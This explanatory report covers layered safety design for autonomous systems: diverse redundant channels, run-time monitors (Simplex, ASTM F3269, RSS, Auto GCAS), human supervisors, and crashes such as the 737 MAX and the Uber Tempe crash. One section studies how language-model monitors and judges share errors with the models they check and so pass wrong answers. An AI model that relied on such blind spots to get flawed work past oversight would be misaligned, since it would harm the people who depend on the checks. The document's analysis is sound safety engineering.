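Let p(A) be the chance that the complex channel fails on a demand, and p(B) the chance that the simple channel is imperfect. Then:

P(both fail) ≤ p(A) × p(B)

A perfect channel never fails, so both channels can fail together only if the simple one is imperfect. In the worst case, an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. Whether the simple channel is perfect is settled before a demand arises, so a failure of the complex channel on a hard demand does not change it. Engineers can therefore multiply p(A), the probability that the complex channel fails on a demand, by p(B), the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, although they could not multiply the two channels' failure rates. If p(A) is 1 in 1,000 and p(B) is 1 in 100, the probability that the system fails on a demand is at most 1 in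 100,000.

Both figures are estimates, and if the engineers have misunderstood what the reactor can do, both may be too low for the same reason. Littlewood and Rushby treat this uncertainty separately and show that a cautious bound is still possible under plausible assumptions. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, later extended the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect". A second channel that can act alone may also cause more false alarms, which matter more on a freeway than they might in a plant that can shut down safely.

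The result strengthens the case for putting simple guards around learned components, but only against hazards that the guard can detect.

### What AI layers share

Bloomfield and Rushby call it naive to estimate how often two AI systems will fail together by multiplying their failure rates. Some scenes are hard for any system to interpret, so two perception systems that each fail on 1 demand in 10,000 will fail together on more than 1 in 100 million. They give the example of a pedestrian whom another car had thrown under the wheels of a robotaxi, and ask whether any training set would have included such a scene. Such cases do not seem to become rarer as developers address them.

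Layers can also depend on the same equipment or information:

| Shared item | How layers could fail together at the closed lane | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Dirt on one camera hides the cones from the driving system, the monitor and the remote operator | Separate sensors for the monitor, preferably of another type |
| Training data | The driving system and a learned monitor have both seen few slanting lines of cones | Separate data, and tests on closures that the driving system missed |
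| Maps | An outdated map leads the route planner into the lane and the driving system to expect it to be open | Live sensor readings that override the map |
| Suppliers | The same faulty chip stops both the main computer and the monitor | A different chip for the monitor |
| Cloud services | An outage cuts off the roadworks feed and the remote operator together | A safe stop that needs no connection |

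Some of these links are hard to see from a system diagram. Two suppliers may buy the same chip, or a company may run its main and backup services in the same data centre. Systems may also share a source of training data. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, perception systems need so many labelled examples that developers often have another AI system do the labelling. If that system labels slanting cones as debris, every system trained on its labels may learn the mistake.

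Cars that depend on the same services can also fail together. A dirty lens affects one car, but a loss of power or communications can affect a whole fleet, as happened to robotaxis during a power cut in San Francisco and an outage in Wuhan.

Separating the layers is harder than the remedies make it seem. If a monitor has its own perception software, it no longer inherits the driving system's mistakes, but the two systems will sometimes disagree about what is on the road, and the car may brake for things that are not there. Merging their pictures into one would reduce these disagreements, but a fault in the merging software could then make both systems fail. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute part of what went wrong in the 2018 Uber crash to poor merging software.

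### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

The best recent measurements come from large language models, which companies increasingly use to check other models' work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models picking wrong answers at random would have agreed a third of the time. When both models were wrong, they chose the same answer about 60 per cent of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had more options, the figure was 42 per cent, against about 13 per cent by chance.

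Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and even unrelated people would often choose the same ones. For safety, though, a question with a tempting wrong answer is a hard case in Eckhardt and Lee's sense, and shared errors on it do harm whatever their cause.

Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A company that buys the two most accurate models may therefore get less diversity than it expects.

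The 60 per cent figure is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often the second is wrong when the first is. It matters when a checker approves any answer that matches its own. Suppose the first model is wrong on 10 per cent of questions, the checker is also wrong on 40 per cent of those, and the two then agree 60 per cent of the time. The share of answers that are wrong and still pass is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 2.4 per cent, compared with zero for a perfect checker.

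Kim and colleagues found this weakness when they used one model to mark other models' answers. The judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. The judge also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their right answers as wrong when it had got the question wrong itself. In this test, a stronger model checking a weaker one, which is an obvious design for a monitor, let through the errors they shared.

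*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies, had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. Correlations between human forecasters' errors are typically 0.1 to 0.3. If three models have errors of equal size and a correlation of 0.77, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error by only about 8 per cent, compared with about 42 per cent if the errors were independent.

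The comparison with people is rough, because the human range comes from earlier research and some of the correlation between the models must come from events that would have surprised anyone. GPT-4o is also an old model, although Kim and colleagues' results give no reason to expect that better models will be more independent. Neither study involved driving, so neither measured how often two perception systems would miss the same cones. Both do show that coming from different companies is poor evidence that two models are independent.

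The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) explains that cost used to be a major obstacle to N-version programming, since N versions cost around N times as much as one, and that people are experimenting with it again now that AI can write programs cheaply. But if similar language models write all the versions, the versions may share mistakes, just as the students' programs did.

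### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show what can happen when a safety assessment counts people as an independent layer. An automatic function, MCAS, pushed the aircraft's nose down if the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep. Two sensors measured this angle, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. A false reading could make MCAS push the nose down when nothing was wrong, and again after the pilots had corrected it.

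Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that the pilots would recognise the unwanted movement within seconds and counter it, if necessary by cutting power to the motor that moved the horizontal tail. The manuals Boeing gave them did not describe MCAS.

In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights, the automated flight-control system MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor.

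That reading also set off other warnings, which made the pilots less able to deal with the hazard it had created. The control column shook to signal a stall, and the pilots' instruments showed conflicting airspeeds and altitudes. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots responded to the unwanted movement without simulating the sensor failure that would cause it, so the test pilots did not face these other alarms. The joint-failure formula requires the chance that pilots would fail given that the sensor had failed, but Boeing had estimated how they would perform against only one symptom of that failure.

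The difference could be very large. Suppose the sensor gives a false reading on 1 flight in 100,000. If pilots fail to cope 1 time in 1,000, a crash follows on 1 flight in 100 million. If the alarms and confusion make them fail half the time, a crash follows on 1 flight in 200,000.

Investigators examined three flights on which crews faced this failure. The evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew on the same aircraft cut power to the tail motor and landed safely. By the time of the Ethiopian flight, Boeing and the regulators had reminded pilots of that procedure, and the crew also cut the power. But they could not turn the tail surface by hand at that speed, and apparently switched the motor back on. Two of the three flights crashed, which is hard to reconcile with Boeing's assumption, although three flights are too few to estimate a failure rate.

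Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and not act if they disagree, and limited how often and how strongly it can push the nose down. The comparison removes the dependence on a single sensor, but the software that reads the sensors can still be a common weakness. Littlewood and Rushby cite an Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in October 2008, which resulted from a poor algorithm for filtering false spikes out of angle-of-attack data, which MCAS also uses. Airbus had used diverse software elsewhere in its flight controls, but that algorithm had no diverse backup.

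## Automatic monitors that intervene during operation

A run-time monitor checks what a system's main controller is about to do and takes over if the result would be dangerous. It has to detect the danger early enough to respond, but if it intervenes too often, people will turn it off. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing added a similar safeguard for a single function, a comparison between two sensors that can stop MCAS from acting.

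### The Simplex design

Engineers often build these monitors in a form they call Simplex, which is one kind of run-time assurance. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper on control systems. They credit Lui Sha, who wrote about the design in 2001, with describing it as "using simplicity to control complexity". It has four parts:

1. The main controller does the job well, but nobody has proved that it is safe. In a robotaxi, this is the learned driving system.
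2. The backup controller does much less, so engineers can verify it thoroughly. It might only brake in a straight line.
3. The monitor predicts where the main controller's next command would take the system, and checks whether that state is safe.
4. The switch passes the command on if the predicted state is safe, and otherwise sends the backup's command.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) puts the rule in a single formula, which in words is:

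command sent = main controller's command, if the predicted next state is safe; otherwise the backup's command

The difficulty is defining "safe". Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. A state is therefore safe only if the backup can prevent harm from that point on, and the switch has to act before the system leaves the last such state.

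A major advantage of Simplex is that the proof does not depend on how the main controller works. A robotaxi company could retrain its driving system every month without having to verify the monitor and the backup again. But the proof does depend on a mathematical model of the vehicle, so if worn brakes slow the car less than the model assumes, the guarantee no longer holds. Hobbs and colleagues say that run-time assurance is meant to add to confidence in the main controller and cannot replace it.

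### Working out when to switch

Suppose the robotaxi approaching the closed lane is travelling at 30 metres per second. The monitor and brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond, and the car then slows at 6 metres per second squared. The distance it needs is:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

= 30 × 0.5 + 30² ÷ (2 × 6) = 15 + 75 = 90 metres

(The earlier figure of 90 metres for this car assumed gentler braking and no delay.)

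If the car can recognise the cones only at 70 metres, braking immediately is not enough. It will travel 15 metres before the brakes take hold, and will still be doing about 56 kilometres an hour when it reaches the cones. The monitor must therefore limit the car's speed before any cones come into view. The highest safe speed, *v*, is the one at which the stopping distance is exactly 70 metres:

0.5*v* + *v*² ÷ 12 = 70, so *v* ≈ 26 metres per second

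This is about 94 kilometres an hour. On a wet road where the car can slow at only 3 metres per second squared, the limit falls to about 19 metres per second. The monitor needs good estimates of the road's grip and the distance at which the car will recognise cones, and either estimate could be wrong.

Engineers can allow for such errors by assuming weak brakes and a short sensor range, but the car will then be slow even on a clear, dry road. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes this trade-off as central to Simplex. Engineers can set simple switching conditions in advance, which need little computing power during operation but may make the monitor overcautious. They can also have the system check its options as it runs, but this may need more computing power than a small onboard computer has.

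### The aviation standard

The standards organisation ASTM published the first edition of its run-time assurance standard, F3269, in 2017. The current edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM wrote it mainly for drones with components that were not developed to aviation's usual standards, such as machine-learning software or parts from the car industry.

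The standard sets two boundaries. The outer one, the "predefined bounds", marks the limit of acceptable behaviour, and crossing it means the protection has failed. The inner one, the "trigger threshold", is where the backup takes over. For the robotaxi, the outer boundary is the line of cones, and the inner one is 90 metres before it when the vehicle is travelling at 30 metres per second. The designer has to account for every delay between the two, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

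A system has coverage only in conditions where a monitor can detect the problem and a backup can also deal with it:

coverage = conditions that at least one monitor handles ∩ conditions that at least one backup handles

The symbol ∩ means that both conditions must hold. ASTM requires designers to work out this coverage and ensure that the system operates only within it. A robotaxi doing 30 metres per second with 70 metres' warning is outside its coverage, even if its monitor and brakes work perfectly. Nagarajan and colleagues say designers must close such gaps with new monitors or backups, or forbid operation there. The robotaxi company could fit a longer-range sensor, cap the speed, or keep the car off freeways at night.

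The monitor, switch and backup must also meet the aviation assurance level for the function they protect. If a failure of the main controller could be catastrophic, these parts need aviation's most rigorous level of development. They may use only data that the system has checked, and the system must detect failures in the parts themselves.

ASTM is less strict about needless interventions. It recommends, but does not require, an acceptable false-alarm rate and measures against "chattering", in which control flips rapidly between the main controller and the backup. One remedy is to set stricter conditions for handing control back than for taking it. For example, the robotaxi's monitor might take over when the car has no distance to spare, but hand control back only when the car has 20 metres. ASTM also advises designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poor main controller.

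### Doers and checkers on the road

In road vehicles, engineers often call the main controller the "doer" and the monitor the "checker". The doer proposes a path, and the checker tests it against fixed rules. If the path fails, the car switches to a simpler manoeuvre, such as braking within its lane.

The checker needs rules that define a dangerous path. The best-known set is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. It covers following distance, cutting in, right of way, places with limited visibility, and the duty to avoid a crash when this is possible without causing another. The minimum distance behind another car is:

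*d* = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)² ÷ (2*b*ᵣ) − *v*f² ÷ (2*b*f)

Here *v*ᵣ and *v*f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ (rho) is the rear car's delay. The rear car accelerates at most at *a* during the delay, then brakes at *b*ᵣ or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than *b*f. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second. The rear car might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared during a 0.5-second delay, and then brakes at 6. The front car can brake at up to 8. The rear car must stay about 39 metres behind. If the obstacle is stationary and the rear car does not accelerate, the formula gives 90 metres, the same as the stopping-distance calculation.

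The 39-metre gap is safe only if the front car brakes no harder than assumed. If it hits a parked truck and stops almost instantly, the car behind will hit it. RSS allows this because it is designed to keep a car from causing a crash, so it protects against the worst behaviour that is reasonably foreseeable rather than the worst possible. This makes freeway driving practical, since other drivers would constantly pull into a 90-metre gap. But the road crew needs protection whoever is to blame. RSS also relies on the positions that the perception system reports, so any errors in them affect the distances it calculates.

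### What a monitor can check

Monitors can check outcomes, the system's internal health, or whether its inputs are unfamiliar. Bloomfield and colleagues divide monitors in a similar way, into guards for behaviour, health and environment. Each has a different weakness:

| What the monitor checks | Robotaxi | Trading algorithm | Insulin pump | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Distance to obstacles, speed | Exposure, meaning how much the firm stands to lose | Insulin delivered per hour | Harm that nobody set a limit for |
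| Internal health | Dirty lens, overheating computer | Price feed that has stopped updating | Blocked tube, low battery | Mistakes that happen while every part works |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Scenes unlike the training data | Price movements unlike any in past data | Glucose patterns that never appeared in trials | Familiar-looking situations that the system misreads |

A health monitor and a distance monitor could both miss a slanting line of traffic cones, but a monitor for unfamiliar inputs might detect it because the driving system's training data contained few such lines.

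### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) write in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* that ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, stresses the need to detect when a system has left its operational design domain and to trigger a safe fallback. Some limits of the domain are easy to check, since a car can compare its position with a map and the time with the permitted hours. It is much harder to detect that a scene differs in some important way from everything in the training data.

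One method uses the perception system's own confidence, assuming this will be lower for unusual inputs. Another measures how far an input is from the training examples. A third, which Bloomfield and Rushby find attractive, uses the car's model of the world to predict its next sensor readings. A large prediction error suggests that the model is wrong, even if the cause is unknown.

The first two methods could fail on the slanting line of cones, because the perception system may classify the cones as stray objects with high confidence, and each cone looks much like others in the training data.

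Al-Refai and colleagues surveyed AI agents in four engineering fields, including autonomous vehicles. They found that all four fields lacked safety guarantees for conditions unlike the training data and made only limited use of run-time monitoring. A robotaxi company would therefore need evidence from the roads where it operates before relying on a run-time monitor to detect such conditions.

Even an excellent detector will produce mostly false alarms if hazards are rare. Suppose that 1 scene in 100,000 is hazardous, and that a detector flags 99 per cent of hazardous scenes and 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 10 million scenes:

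- 100 are hazardous, and the detector flags 99 of them.
- 9,999,900 are harmless, and the detector flags about 10,000 of them.

Only about 1 alarm in 100 is correct. Raising the sensitivity to 100 per cent would add only one correct alarm, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 in 100,000 would make about half the alarms correct.

If a car meets a new scene every 10 seconds, this detector will raise a false alarm about once every three hours. That may be acceptable if the car only slows slightly, but not if it makes an emergency stop. It therefore makes sense to pair uncertain alarms with mild responses and reserve hard braking for monitors that are rarely wrong.

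### Hazards that nobody foresaw

A common argument for monitoring outcomes is that it can catch hazards the designers never thought of. For example, a fixed limit on an insulin pump's hourly dose applies whether the excessive dose comes from a software bug, a faulty glucose sensor, a typing mistake or a hacker, so the designers did not have to list these causes. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar argument for cars. Many circumstances lead to crashes, but in the last second there are only a few useful responses, mainly braking and swerving, so the monitor does not need to identify the circumstances.

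One objection is that outcome monitors still have to sense the outcome. The pump can measure how much insulin it delivers with simple, reliable equipment, but a car has to detect other road users, which is much harder.

Someone also has to decide which outcomes count as harm. A monitor that limits high insulin doses does not protect a patient who gets too little, which can also be fatal. In cars, a monitor for forward collisions covers only some crashes. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US government study that sorted 5.9 million crashes involving human drivers into 37 categories. They also report American Automobile Association tests in which automatic emergency braking helped somewhat with rear-end collisions but not at all with side collisions at junctions. In San Francisco, robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews dozens of times, which would not have triggered a collision monitor.

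The list of harms is much shorter than the list of causes and changes less. Once the company adds a limit on low doses, that limit protects against every cause of underdosing that shows up in the pump's own delivery record. Measuring an outcome is also often easier than understanding a situation, as with a guard that brakes for any solid object.

This is a good reply, but it narrows the original claim to harms that the designers foresaw and the system can sense. Outcome monitors can catch those harms even when their causes were unforeseen. The company has to rely on other sources, such as complaints and incident reports, to find kinds of harm that nobody thought to measure, like a robotaxi blocking a fire engine.

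### When stopping is not safe

A monitor also needs a safe action to take, and which action is safe depends on where the car is. Stopping is usually right on a quiet street at 30 kilometres an hour, but a car that stops in its lane on a freeway becomes an obstacle. A driver approaching from behind at 30 metres per second, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, needs 120 metres to stop. The driver may not have that much room if the stopped car is just past a bend.

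Driving to the shoulder avoids this danger but requires a working perception system, which may be what has failed. Moving can also make an injury worse, as when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while trying to pull over. The best choice depends on what still works and who is nearby, so a fixed response will sometimes be wrong. ASTM requires monitors with several backups to have an order of priority among them, and suggests choosing the one with the lowest risk.

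An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its backup system has to keep it flying or end the flight somewhere harmless. The German Aerospace Center has studied a cargo drone with a monitor that terminates the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area. This is acceptable only because the drone flies over unpopulated land and the monitor acts before the drone can reach a town, where terminating the flight could kill people.

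For a patient who cannot breathe unaided, a ventilator that stops is as dangerous as one that malfunctions. If the software that adjusts the breathing pattern fails, the machine should sound an alarm and continue with a simple pattern at a fixed rate and pressure. If it cannot do that, a nurse may have to squeeze air into the patient's lungs with a hand-operated bag. The hospital therefore has to provide both the bag and a person close enough to use it as part of the backup.

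These examples suggest that designers should choose the backup before they design the monitor. The stopping-distance calculation gives a trigger point only because braking is the chosen response. With a different response, the monitor would have to act at a different time and might need different sensors.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is probably the best-documented run-time monitor that can take control. It prevents pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground, which can happen when they are disoriented or have passed out in a tight turn. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

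In Simplex terms, the pilot is the main controller. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes how the collision-avoidance system locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map and compares its projected path with the terrain. If a collision is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the danger has passed.

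In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona during a turn at nearly 9g. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. He could not respond to the spoken warnings in the cockpit or to his instructor, who was shouting over the radio for him to recover. At about the instructor's third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over, which it could do without detecting that the pilot had passed out, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

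By the autumn of 2010, the system had made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure, according to the U.S. Air Force. It entered service on F-16s in 2014. Hobbs and Li (2023) report in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* that it had saved 13 pilots in 12 aircraft by 2023. The Air Force has also used it on the F-35 since 2019, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*.

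The number of saves leaves out how often the system failed to prevent a crash or intervened needlessly. The laboratory claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes, which matches the design target that engineers based on past accidents. DefenceTalk reports 34 such F-16 accidents between 1992 and 2004, or between two and three a year, whereas the system has saved 12 aircraft, or a little over one a year. The size of the fleet and the amount of flying changed between the two periods, so the share of crashes the system prevents cannot be worked out from these rates. Even so, in cases like the one over Arizona, it is hard to see what else would have saved the pilot.

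At first, pilots met the system with "fierce resistance", according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021). They had reason to be wary, because older warning-only systems gave too many alerts and some pilots turned them off. A review in 2005 and 2006 found that these systems had not reduced the rate of such crashes in fighters.

The developers therefore measured how late the system had to intervene for pilots not to consider it a nuisance. In 1997 flight tests, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The results suggested that the system should intervene no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a hard pull-up would still clear the ground. That margin had to cover all the errors in the map, the sensors and the predicted path.

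The developers also ranked their goals. The system should first do no harm, then avoid interfering with the mission, and then prevent collisions. Collision prevention was the system's purpose, but it came last because the system could not prevent collisions if pilots switched it off.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015) and found that the pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots also valued its reliability, its familiar pull-up manoeuvre and a display that showed when it was about to act. The group was small and unusual, and interviews cannot show how much each factor mattered. But in another study, cited by Hobbs and Li, one pilot said that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Lyons and colleagues also warn that pilots may trust the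 system so much that they fly more dangerously.

A robotaxi company can copy this approach by measuring which interventions people find needless and delaying the monitor's action as far as safety allows. This will be harder for the company than it was for the Air Force, because the ground doesn't move and can be mapped in advance, whereas a road crew can put out cones in minutes. Auto GCAS also has to prevent only collisions with the ground, and its developers built a separate system to stop aircraft from hitting each other. Passengers may not be able to switch off a robotaxi's monitor, but if it brakes needlessly too often, the company will be under pressure to make it less sensitive.

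## Human supervision as a layer

An automatic monitor can take only the actions that engineers have given it, so most autonomous services also rely on people who can step in. These supervisors may be a nurse who approves each dose, a safety driver who watches the road, or a remote assistant who responds only when a car sends a help request, and each protects against different failures.

### Approving, watching and answering

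Hobbs and Li distinguish people who are "in", "on" and "out of" the loop. A person in the loop approves each action before the system takes it, which suits decisions with plenty of time between them, such as planning a flight path. A person on the loop monitors the system and guides it while it acts, which suits work that moves too fast for approvals. When people are out of the loop, the system acts alone, perhaps because it cannot regularly communicate with anyone. A robotaxi's remote assistant combines these roles, because the car drives alone until it requests help and then waits for a person to answer.

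The four conditions for a layer give different results for each job:

| Condition | Approves each action (nurse confirming insulin doses) | Watches and can interrupt (safety driver) | Answers requests (remote assistant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives a signal | Yes, with every proposed dose | Only while looking, or if an alarm sounds | Only if the car asks |
| Recognises the problem | Only if the nurse has information besides the pump's own reading | Only if attention and skill have held up | Only if the video and the question reveal it |
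| Has authority to act | Yes, by refusing | Yes, through the brakes and steering wheel | Often only to advise or confirm |
| Acts in time | Yes, if the dose can wait | Only if the hazard leaves a few seconds | Only if an assistant is free and the car can wait safely |

A remote assistant cannot keep a car out of a closed lane if the driving system classifies the cones as stray objects with high confidence, because the car does not request help and nobody looks at the camera image. A safety driver in the car might see the cones and brake, if still paying attention after weeks without a problem.

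### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation can make the supervisor's job harder while also making it more important. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest.
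2. The operator's remaining job is to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.
3. Taking over requires physical skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator who has only been watching may overcorrect like a beginner.
4. It also requires knowledge of the process, which people gain by controlling it and seeing the results, and recall easily only if they use it often.
5. It requires a current picture of what the process is doing, which takes time to build. Operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for it.
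6. The operator has to take over when something has already gone wrong, and so needs more skill than usual.
7. Automation therefore gives the operator a task that only someone already in control could do well.

People also find it hard to keep watching for rare events. Bainbridge cited experiments from 1950 on this ability, called vigilance, and concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Engineers can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

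Bainbridge pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually learned to run it by hand. Their successors would not have that experience, so a company's early record with human supervisors could be better than its later one.

Automation can still make a service safer overall, even if its operators lose practice. Suppose a plant has 100 emergencies a year and its practised operators mishandle 1 in 100, so it has one accident a year. Automation cuts the emergencies to one a year, but the operators, now out of practice, mishandle half of them, so the plant has an accident every two years. However, an assessor who still used the old figure of 1 in 100 would predict only one accident a century.

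### Attention and takeover time

"Automation complacency" is researchers' term for paying too little attention to a reliable automatic system. The US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) summarises the evidence. Researchers have found complacency in experiments on simulated industrial monitoring and on air traffic control, and in studies of plane crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. Complacency is weaker in simple tasks. People are also worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail, so improving a driving system can make its safety driver less effective.

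Takeover studies measure how quickly people respond to a car's request to take control. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator, perhaps reading or watching a video, until the request comes. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles on the subject in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They counted takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking, which excludes the time needed to finish the manoeuvre.

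Much of the evidence comes from a meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues (2019), *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Across 520 cases, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual cases ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded in real cars, the average was 1.14 seconds, perhaps because test drivers expect trouble. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic.

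These averages can mislead designers, because a minority of drivers take much longer than the rest. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second is 150 metres from a closed lane when it asks its driver to take over. A driver who takes 2.72 seconds has 68 metres left when braking begins. At 6 metres per second squared the car needs 75 metres to stop, so it reaches the closed lane at about 32 kilometres an hour. A driver who takes five seconds reaches it before braking.

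Liang and colleagues found that results improved when drivers had somewhat more warning than they needed, but got worse when the warning came much too early. Drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. The reviewers therefore recommend predicting how long each driver will need and adding a buffer, although they say this needs more research.

Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when the alert used sound or vibration, and when they weren't holding a device or looking at something else. They also responded faster if they had already faced a takeover in the same experiment. This fits Bainbridge's point about practice, but it also suggests that response times are shorter in the laboratory than in real driving, since a volunteer who has just had one emergency is likely to expect another, while a safety driver may go for months without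 one.

### The Tempe crash

The fatal Uber crash of 2018 took place in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March. The test car was driving itself at about 71 kilometres an hour as it approached a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, and had slowed only to about 63 when it hit and killed her. The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the driver:

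| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman by radar and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "unknown object", "vehicle" and "bicycle", and predicts that the object is either still or moving along the next lane | Looking down |
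| 1.5 | Finds an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Finds a bicycle directly in the car's path, and holds back braking for one second | Looking down, then looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Starts to steer left |

The driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The software had detected the woman early enough, but it discarded her previous positions each time it reclassified her, so it could not work out that she was steadily crossing the road. It also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's safety drivers had occasionally encountered them and had trained for them.

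Volvo had built the car with collision warning and emergency braking, but Uber set both to switch off whenever its own system was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes were not designed to prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman moved. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 16 kilometres an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an obvious interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed track with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

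Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent hard braking for false alarms. The driver received no alert during that second. When it ended, the system was programmed to brake hard only if this could avoid the collision, not just to make it less severe. By then, hard braking could no longer avoid the collision.

All of these decisions relied on the safety driver, and Uber had weakened that layer as well. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. It had cameras facing its drivers, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and Uber had given this driver a performance award for the previous quarter. She looked down towards her phone for 34 per cent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads before the crash. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

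The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the collision. That is enough time for a driver who responds in 1.14 seconds, the average in road tests, but the 2.72-second average from the meta-analysis would be fast enough for only part of that range. An attentive driver would probably have saved her, but with little time to spare.

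The investigators described the driver's distraction as a typical effect of complacency, but choosing to stream a show is arguably different from losing concentration on a dull task. Either way, Uber could have discovered the problem by watching its own recordings. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's safeguards could stay on. It also put a second person back in the car and began monitoring attention in real time.

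### How many assistants a fleet needs

A robotaxi service has no safety driver, and each remote assistant serves many cars. The average number of assistants busy at any moment is:

assistants busy = vehicles × minutes of help per request ÷ minutes between requests

If 1,000 vehicles each need one minute of help every two hours, an average of about 8 assistants (1,000 × 1 ÷ 120) will be busy at once. The company needs more than 8 on duty because requests arrive unevenly. If requests arrive at random and independently, a standard queueing formula shows that about 18 per cent would wait with 12 assistants on duty, and about 3 per cent with 15.

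These figures no longer hold when one event makes all the cars request help together. If every car needed help ten times as often, about 83 requests would arrive each minute, but 15 assistants could answer only 15 of them. Within ten minutes, more than 400 cars would be waiting. The queue would stop growing only when about 800 of the 1,000 cars were in it, each waiting nearly an hour for one minute of help.

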